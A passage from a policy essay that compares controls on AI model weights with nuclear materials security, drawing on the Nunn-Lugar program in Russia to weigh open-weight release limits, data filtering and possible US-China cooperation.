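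Running a model becomes cheaper too. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip match the best models from a year or less earlier. A group that waits may therefore be able to get a dangerous capability without stealing weights or using a server.

Uranium enrichment has also become easier, but far more slowly. The early American plants forced uranium gas through porous barriers and used about 2,400 kilowatt-hours of electricity for each standard unit of enrichment work. Modern centrifuges use about 50. Spread over the years from 1945 to 2013, when the United States closed its last plant of the old type, that reduction averages about 6% a year. At that rate, a hundredfold reduction takes about 80 years. Centrifuge plants are also smaller and easier to hide, which has helped several governments, but no terrorist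 group has built one.

### Using the delay to adapt

Toner concludes that nonproliferation is the wrong approach to misuse because any particular dangerous capability, such as helping a novice make smallpox, gets cheaper to develop every year. The cost of reaching the frontier, by contrast, keeps rising, so a government that wants to know who is building the most powerful model can watch the largest computing clusters.

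She asks readers to imagine that making a bomb took less and less uranium, and that the uranium needed less and less enrichment. At first, inspectors could watch the big stocks and plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large piece of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. Controls on AI would become steadily more intrusive in the same way, and would still fail.

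Toner wants governments to treat the gap between closed and open models as an "adaptation buffer", a period when they know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Governments could help power companies and hospitals improve their computer security, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and expand disease monitoring. She also supports modest delays, keeping new models private for months or years before anyone publishes an equivalent, because this lengthens the buffer.

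Toner criticizes the strategy of Hendrycks and colleagues, which she reads as an attempt to indefinitely prevent dangerous models from spreading. That reading fits their proposal that governments should never allow the release of a model with an expert virologist's skill. But they expect their controls to work only for a time, and they want governments to use that time for much the same preparations. Toner also says many supporters of nonproliferation, when pressed, turn out to want a delay of a year or two.

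Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists, make a similar case in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They write that nuclear controls were enormously costly even with uranium as a physical bottleneck. AI has no such bottleneck, and rivals can match a new model within months. To keep capabilities from spreading, a government would need to license models, restrict open weights and perhaps limit where researchers can travel. It would also be relying entirely on one barrier, which a cheaper training method could suddenly remove.

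Kapoor and Narayanan prefer defences that work wherever an attack comes from. Someone with instructions for a biological weapon still has to buy materials, get equipment and learn laboratory skills, and governments can interfere with each step now. For software, they point to automated tools that have found flaws faster than any human for years. Anyone could download these tools, which mostly helped defenders.

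GLM-5.3 somewhat weakens that precedent. In October Epoch AI reported that the model had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users. Finding and fixing a flaw first doesn't protect people if attackers can read the fix and use it before the update arrives. Developers can still adapt by shortening that interval, but this is harder than running a better flaw-finding tool.

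Toner doubts adaptation would be enough if several new dangers arrived within a few years, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government has a poor record of funding this sort of work.

### Why a few months can matter

Someone who wants to guard weights can accept most of this and still argue that the newest capabilities are the most dangerous, because nobody has prepared for them. On this view, protection matters most in the months before open models catch up. Mythos Preview is the best example. Anthropic gave it first to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. If thieves had published the weights in April, attackers could have searched for the same flaws at the same time.

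The value of a delay depends on how quickly the defenders work. If software companies fix 15% of their remaining serious flaws each month, a delay of six and a half months would let them fix about 65% of the flaws. If a government needs three years to stockpile vaccines and masks at a steady pace, the same delay would let it build only 18% of the stockpile. A half-year lead therefore helps a good deal against hacking and much less against an engineered disease. Even within computer security, it helps some defenders more than others, since a hospital can't replace its equipment as fast as a browser company can issue an update.

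Adaptation and guarding therefore depend on each other more than the essays' titles suggest. Theft of a model removes the buffer that Toner wants to use for adaptation, and guarding that buffer is hardly worth the effort if nobody uses it.

### Limits on open release

If every capable developer obeyed a ban on publishing models above some level of danger, a group with $10 million would have to wait for training costs to fall. On the figures above, this would lengthen the delay from about half a year to between two and four and a half years, which could be long enough to build a vaccine stockpile.

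A ban on releasing model weights would need nearly every developer to comply. In July, AISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, an open model released in June, did about as well on short hacking tasks as a closed model from February. DeepSeek's best open model did about as well as a closed model from November. If Z.ai alone had kept its weights private, publicly available models would have been less than three months further behind closed ones. An American ban would have changed even less, since both open models are Chinese.

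In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI says developers "shouldn’t open-source dangerous capabilities", because criminals adapt faster than hospitals do. Hugging Face's head, Clem Delangue, replies that his company used an open model to help defend itself during a breach, and that others can do the same. The White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing the hacking abilities of certain closed models reportedly leaves out open ones, which nobody can withdraw after release.

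That irreversibility is the best argument for a threshold. If a government delays a harmless model by six months, researchers and companies lose six months of valuable private, adaptable use, but they can still have the model afterwards. The government can't undo the release of a dangerous model. So there is a good case for requiring tests before release, and a pause when the results are bad, even if a permanent ban proves impossible. Testers should remove a model's safeguards before they measure its capabilities, since users will be able to remove them too. They should also allow for some improvement after release, because users can train an open model further.

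Z.ai's two-week pause was a voluntary version of this, but it was far too short for most defenders. A three-month pause would have given them about one and a half times as long as the gap Lee and Barry measured.

### Removing the dangerous part before release

Diluting highly enriched uranium (HEU) makes it useless to terrorists while keeping it in commercial use. In 1993 Russia agreed to dilute 500 tonnes of HEU from dismantled weapons and sell it to the United States as power-station fuel. The program finished in 2013 and eliminated about 18,000 of the IAEA's significant quantities. Mixing 1 kg of 90% enriched uranium with 22.5 kg of natural uranium gives 23.5 kg at about 4.5%, which can fuel a reactor but can't be used to make a bomb. A government with centrifuges could enrich it again, with most of the work already done, but a terrorist group could not.

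A developer can attempt something similar by filtering the training data, so that a model never trains on papers that would help someone make a biological weapon. The developer could then publish the weights with most of their usefulness intact. Researchers at EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute tried this in 2025 on models with 6.9 billion weights. The filtered models were no worse at unrelated tasks, and they still showed little knowledge of biological threats after the researchers trained them on up to 300 million tokens of the missing material.

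Filtering is much better than teaching a finished model to refuse, because users can easily undo the refusal training. But 300 million tokens of training is a small test. For a model of that size, it takes roughly nine hours on a single H100, or less than $30 of rented computing, whereas re-enriching diluted uranium takes an enrichment plant. The researchers also found that a filtered model could use dangerous information when somebody included it in the question. Diluted uranium has no equivalent weakness, because a group can't use it in a bomb without re-enriching it.

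Filtering also requires separating the dangerous knowledge from the rest. That looks possible for some of biology, where a fairly small body of specialised work covers the worst agents. It looks much harder for hacking, since finding and repairing a flaw in a program requires most of the knowledge an attacker needs.

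## Getting rival states to guard what they hold

The best open-weight models come from China, and the US government can't order a Chinese developer to guard its weights or keep them private. The United States had a similar problem with Soviet uranium in 1991, and dealt with it by paying to secure its former enemy's material.

### Why Washington paid

A bomb made from stolen Russian uranium could go off in New York as easily as in Moscow, so poor security at a Russian site endangered Americans. Suppose an upgrade at a site costs $30 million and lowers the chance of a terrorist nuclear attack on the United States by one in 100,000. At Bunn's estimate of $4 trillion per attack, the upgrade is worth $40 million to Washington. If Moscow expects only a tenth as much damage to Russia, the upgrade is worth $4 million to Moscow, which is less than it costs, so Moscow won't buy it even if it has the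 money. Bunn reports that Nunn and Lugar saw the program in much this way, as an investment in American security.

In 1992 Russia didn't have the money to guard its fissile material properly, and its nuclear workers went unpaid for months at a time. This poverty made theft more likely, but it also made Russia willing to accept help. The reformers who ran the government wanted close ties with Washington as well.

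Congress attached conditions that made the help less welcome. The money had to go to American firms where possible. The president had to certify that each recipient met standards on matters such as arms control and human rights. Bill Clinton did this every year, but George W. Bush refused to certify Russia's compliance with its arms control commitments, which held up urgent work for months. Recipients also had to let Americans inspect how they used the aid. Russian hawks took all this as a plot to disarm and dominate their country.

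Paying a rival could also go wrong in simpler ways. At Russia's request, the United States spent more than $100 million on a factory to destroy missile fuel. Russia then used the fuel for something else without telling Washington, and the factory stood idle.

### Scientists and officials

The officials negotiating for the two governments had little to gain from better security at any particular site, and they risked their careers if secrets leaked or money disappeared. Scientists at the sites got money, interesting work and the respect of American colleagues, so they had good reason to press Moscow for permission.

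The weapons scientists also trusted each other more than the officials did. Some had worked together in the 1980s on experiments for verifying arms control, and they spent 1992 and 1993 on basic physics before starting joint work on security. Talmadge puts the cost of their first security projects at less than $2 million. Siegfried Hecker, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory, described their method as "you work your government, we'll work our government". After one demonstration, Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, moved the exhibits to his office and showed them to hundreds of officials.

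American officials had meanwhile offered to pay for repairs at the five or ten Russian sites with the most urgent weaknesses. The Russians turned the offer down because they saw it as showing their worst sites to possible spies while American companies collected the money. They accepted an exchange of visits instead. Russian experts toured part of the plutonium complex at Hanford, in Washington state, and Americans then saw the equivalent part of Mayak, in the Urals. Mayak's security chief had orders to show the Americans exactly as much as the Russians had seen at Hanford.

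### The dispute over access

Russia would not let foreigners into some sites. For these, the laboratories devised a substitute called "assurances". Russia would supply photographs and video of the installed equipment, reports on how it was working, and certificates signed by senior officials. In the winter of 1997–98 the two governments agreed to use assurances at the four plants that assembled and dismantled warheads, which held many tonnes of bomb material.

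By then the American laboratories were losing control of the program. Officials at the Department of Energy had merged it with their own in 1997 because the scientists had picked projects building by building without a clear order of priority, and some had only an indirect connection with security. But the officials then wrote new standards for Russian sites without asking the Russians. According to Bunn, they didn't let the Russians see the standards, yet cancelled contracts that failed to meet them.

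In 1999 the department refused to sign new contracts at six of the most sensitive weapons sites unless Americans could go inside. It kept refusing even after the two countries signed another agreement that October accepting assurances. The refusal embarrassed the Russian scientists who had told their government that the Americans were reliable. It also convinced the Russian security services, whose power was growing under Vladimir Putin, that the Americans had come to spy. In early 2006 the only American-funded upgrades at the warhead plants were some exit detectors that predated the dispute.

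The Russian navy avoided most of this. In January 2001, American teams still could not enter 73% of the relevant buildings at Russia's weapons laboratories, but they could enter all of them at the navy's fuel sites. The navy had insisted on working with a small, unchanging group of Americans. It also used a Moscow research centre, the Kurchatov Institute, to organise the projects, so Russians with security clearances were always available to push for the next step.

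Talmadge may blame American officials for too much. Putin's security services would probably have restricted access anyway, and Bunn thinks central control was bound to tighten somewhat once the program involved hundreds of experts. He also credits presidents with breaking deadlocks, as Bush and Putin did in 2005. In his view, new approaches to nuclear security succeed when they start with presidents or technical experts, and usually fail when they depend on the officials in between.

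The two governments also quarreled over taxes and liability. Washington insisted that Russia not tax the aid. The original agreement freed the United States from any liability for accidents during the work, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Reducing Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2012). Moscow's objections to the liability terms reportedly almost ended the program in 2006 (the Arms Control Association's *Nunn-Lugar Program Scaled Back*).

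### Buying the uranium

The 1993 deal to dilute 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium (HEU) went further, because it paid Russia to give material up. The original terms valued the deal at about $12 billion over twenty years, or roughly $670,000 for each of the IAEA's significant quantities, compared with the about $1 million that Kazakhstan received. An American company bought the diluted uranium and resold it to power stations, so electricity customers covered most of the cost and Congress didn't have to vote the money every year. Selling a product was probably also easier on Russia's pride than accepting aid.

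The deal did less to prevent theft than its size suggests. Bunn, Malin and colleagues argue in *Preventing Nuclear Terrorism* (2016) that a building with 100 tonnes of bomb material carries about the same risk of theft as one with 10 tonnes, since thieves probably couldn't carry off even the smaller amount. A building stops being a target only when it is emptied. They also observe that nearly all confirmed thefts involved powders and other loose forms, apparently from plants that process material in bulk. The uranium had to pass through such plants to be diluted, so the purchase may have slightly raised the risk of theft while it lasted, though it also brought in money to pay their workers.

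A government can't buy model weights in this way, because the seller can keep a copy. It could only pay a developer for a promise not to publish them, and it would have to keep paying for as long as the promise mattered. Other companies might then train dangerous models to be paid for withholding them. The uranium deal carried little such risk, because the Soviet Union had stopped making HEU for weapons several years earlier.

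### How the work in Russia ended

As Russia grew richer, it had less reason to put up with the conditions. Bunn wrote in 2006 that Russia was no longer desperate for American money, disliked American lectures, and would cooperate only as an equal. In October 2012 Moscow announced that it would not renew the agreement when it expired the following year. A National Security Council spokesman cited in The Moscow Times' *US and Russia Sign New Anti Proliferation Deal* said the Kremlin objected to the program's "very aggressive and intrusive" approach. Digges (2013) reports that the Russian foreign ministry also complained that the Americans were seeing too many military secrets and treating Russia as a charity case.

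Russia instead proposed an equal partnership in which the two countries would use their experience to help others, the Carnegie Endowment (2015) recounts. American managers delayed or halted many projects while they waited for the result of the negotiations, the Arms Control Association reports. The replacement agreement of June 2013 ended American help with dismantling missiles, bombers and chemical weapons, but the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation expected most of the work on nuclear security to continue. Relations collapsed after Russia seized Crimea in March 2014, and by the end of the year Russia had refused further help with securing its bomb material.

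The United States and Russia stopped cooperating on uranium security because of their dispute over Ukraine, although both still had an interest in keeping uranium from terrorists. Russia still had the fences and alarms, and the staff who had learned to use them, but the Americans could no longer help replace worn-out equipment. The diluted uranium and the buildings that no longer held any bomb material needed no further cooperation.

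Everything else depended on whether Russia wanted to keep spending money on nuclear security. Bunn had doubted years before that it did. In 2005 a leading Russian expert put funding at 30% of what was needed, and the security chief of Russia's nuclear agency insisted that terrorists could not possibly make a bomb even if they had the material. A government that thinks this won't spend much on security, even if it has been given equipment.

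### Whether China would do the same

Hendrycks and colleagues expect that China could come to guard its AI chips out of self-interest, as Russia had reason to guard its uranium. China does have this interest, since someone could use a stolen model against Shanghai as easily as against Chicago. QOSHE's *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (April 2026) similarly argues that a dangerous model from either country threatens both. But Russia had the same kind of interest, and upgrading its sites still took years of American money and persuasion.

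Chinese developers can pay their own security staff, so the danger of theft by unpaid workers is much smaller than it was in Russia, but American money would also have much less influence. Washington could instead offer to license more chips in return for inventories and inspections. That offer may not be worth much either. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chip it can buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own (Reuters, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

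Chinese developers also publish many of their strongest models, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. Paying for better security would help protect only the models they intend to keep private.

Private ownership makes contact harder too. The Russian sites belonged to the state, and Mikhailov could approve a project after a weekend of telephone calls. An AI program would have to involve companies that compete for the same customers, and the American government accuses several of them of copying American models. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that such accusations add to the mistrust between the governments, although experts still see room for cooperation on weaknesses that both countries share.

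A more basic difficulty is that the United States and China each fear theft by the other. The United States did not want to steal Russian uranium, so it lost nothing by helping Russia secure it. But American and Chinese intelligence agencies may well want access to the other country's models. If American engineers taught a Chinese developer to keep out the world's best hackers, they would also be teaching it to keep out American government hackers. They would reveal which defences they trust, and might help to protect a Chinese lead if China ever gained one.

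Help against terrorists and criminals would reveal much less. RAND has already published the measures it recommends at SL3, so Chinese developers don't need the US government to tell them what to do. They may need a reason to spend the money, though, and the Chinese government is better placed to give them one.

The Russian work is most useful as a guide to checking a rival's stock without seeing all of it. Bunn suggested that the United States and Russia exchange lists of their warheads' serial numbers and locations, encrypted so that an inspector could open only one entry at a time. China could give the United States a similar list of its AI chips. An American inspector would choose an entry, China would supply the key to it, and the inspector would check that the chip was there. China couldn't secretly change the other entries afterwards, and the United States wouldn't learn where the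 other chips were. But inspectors couldn't use the list to find chips that China had left off it, and China might still refuse to let them in.

No one seems to have published a proposal for a full Nunn-Lugar program for AI, in which the United States would pay for security at Chinese companies. The closest is probably Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). It recommends bringing more scientists into unofficial and semi-official talks between the two countries, with American national laboratories organising some of the talks. This would revive the kind of expert contact that worked in Russia, but without the money or the work at sites.

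### Where the two governments stand

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met three times between May and November 2026. Shortly before their September summit in Washington, Trump said AI would be a big topic but added, "I want to leave it exactly where it is" (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). The governments still agreed to set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents and to hold talks on AI in November (Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)). The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and Beijing calls them the AI Dialogue (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)).

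On 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, nobody had publicly explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

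The Commerce Department tightened its chip controls on 16 November. Three days later, in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that AI should have "minimum guardrails", but Trump said they had not discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). Bessent added that both leaders wanted humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI. It isn't clear from public reports whether the specialists held their own talks in November. The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

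None of these announced commitments deals with guarding weights or tracking chips. The incident channel comes closest, if the two governments decide that the theft of a model counts as an incident.

### Narrower forms of cooperation

Warning the other side about a theft would give its software companies and health agencies time to prepare. But the government that sends the warning has to admit that one of its companies lost a dangerous model, and Russian officials found it hard to make similar admissions about uranium. If governments agreed on a rule for reporting thefts, warnings would be routine and would look less like confessions. For example, each government could promise to report within two days any suspected theft of a model that scores above a set level on a hacking test.

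Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need to make a habit of talking before they face an emergency. The Russian experience supports this, because the scientists who secured the first sites had already known each other for years.

Common security standards look achievable too. Each government could require its own companies to meet the same published standard for security against criminals and terrorists, and use its own inspectors. Neither could be sure that the other was enforcing the standard, but this matters less than it would for a limit on missiles. A country gains an advantage by secretly building extra missiles, but if it secretly neglects its developers' security, it mostly increases its own risk of theft.

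Proposals differ on how ambitious the official talks should be. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose a modest exchange of technical methods with no negotiation. They would send technical experts with the senior officials, partly because a 2024 meeting in Geneva stalled, and would keep export controls and policy on open models off the agenda. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) goes further and recommends discussing how fast the most advanced AI should develop and what safety research the countries could share.

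Leaving open models out would make the talks easier to hold, but it would also leave out the most likely way for a dangerous Chinese model to reach a terrorist group. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree that nobody may release the most dangerous weights. This ban would hurt Chinese companies more than American ones, which rely less on open models to win users abroad. Trump is also unlikely to agree to it, since he said in Shenzhen that he would not allow strong regulation meant to suppress the technology.

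A smaller agreement might still be possible, for both governments to test models before release and delay any that exceed an agreed level of danger. They would first have to measure danger in the same way, so the exchange of testing methods that Bessent described would be a sensible start. American and Chinese experts who have met regularly since 2019 have also considered whether the two countries could coordinate against misuse by terrorists and criminals, and whether that would be enough without help from others (essays in Brookings' *AI risks from non state actors*). Coordination between the two might not be enough to limit releases, because developers elsewhere, such as Mistral in France, also publish weights.
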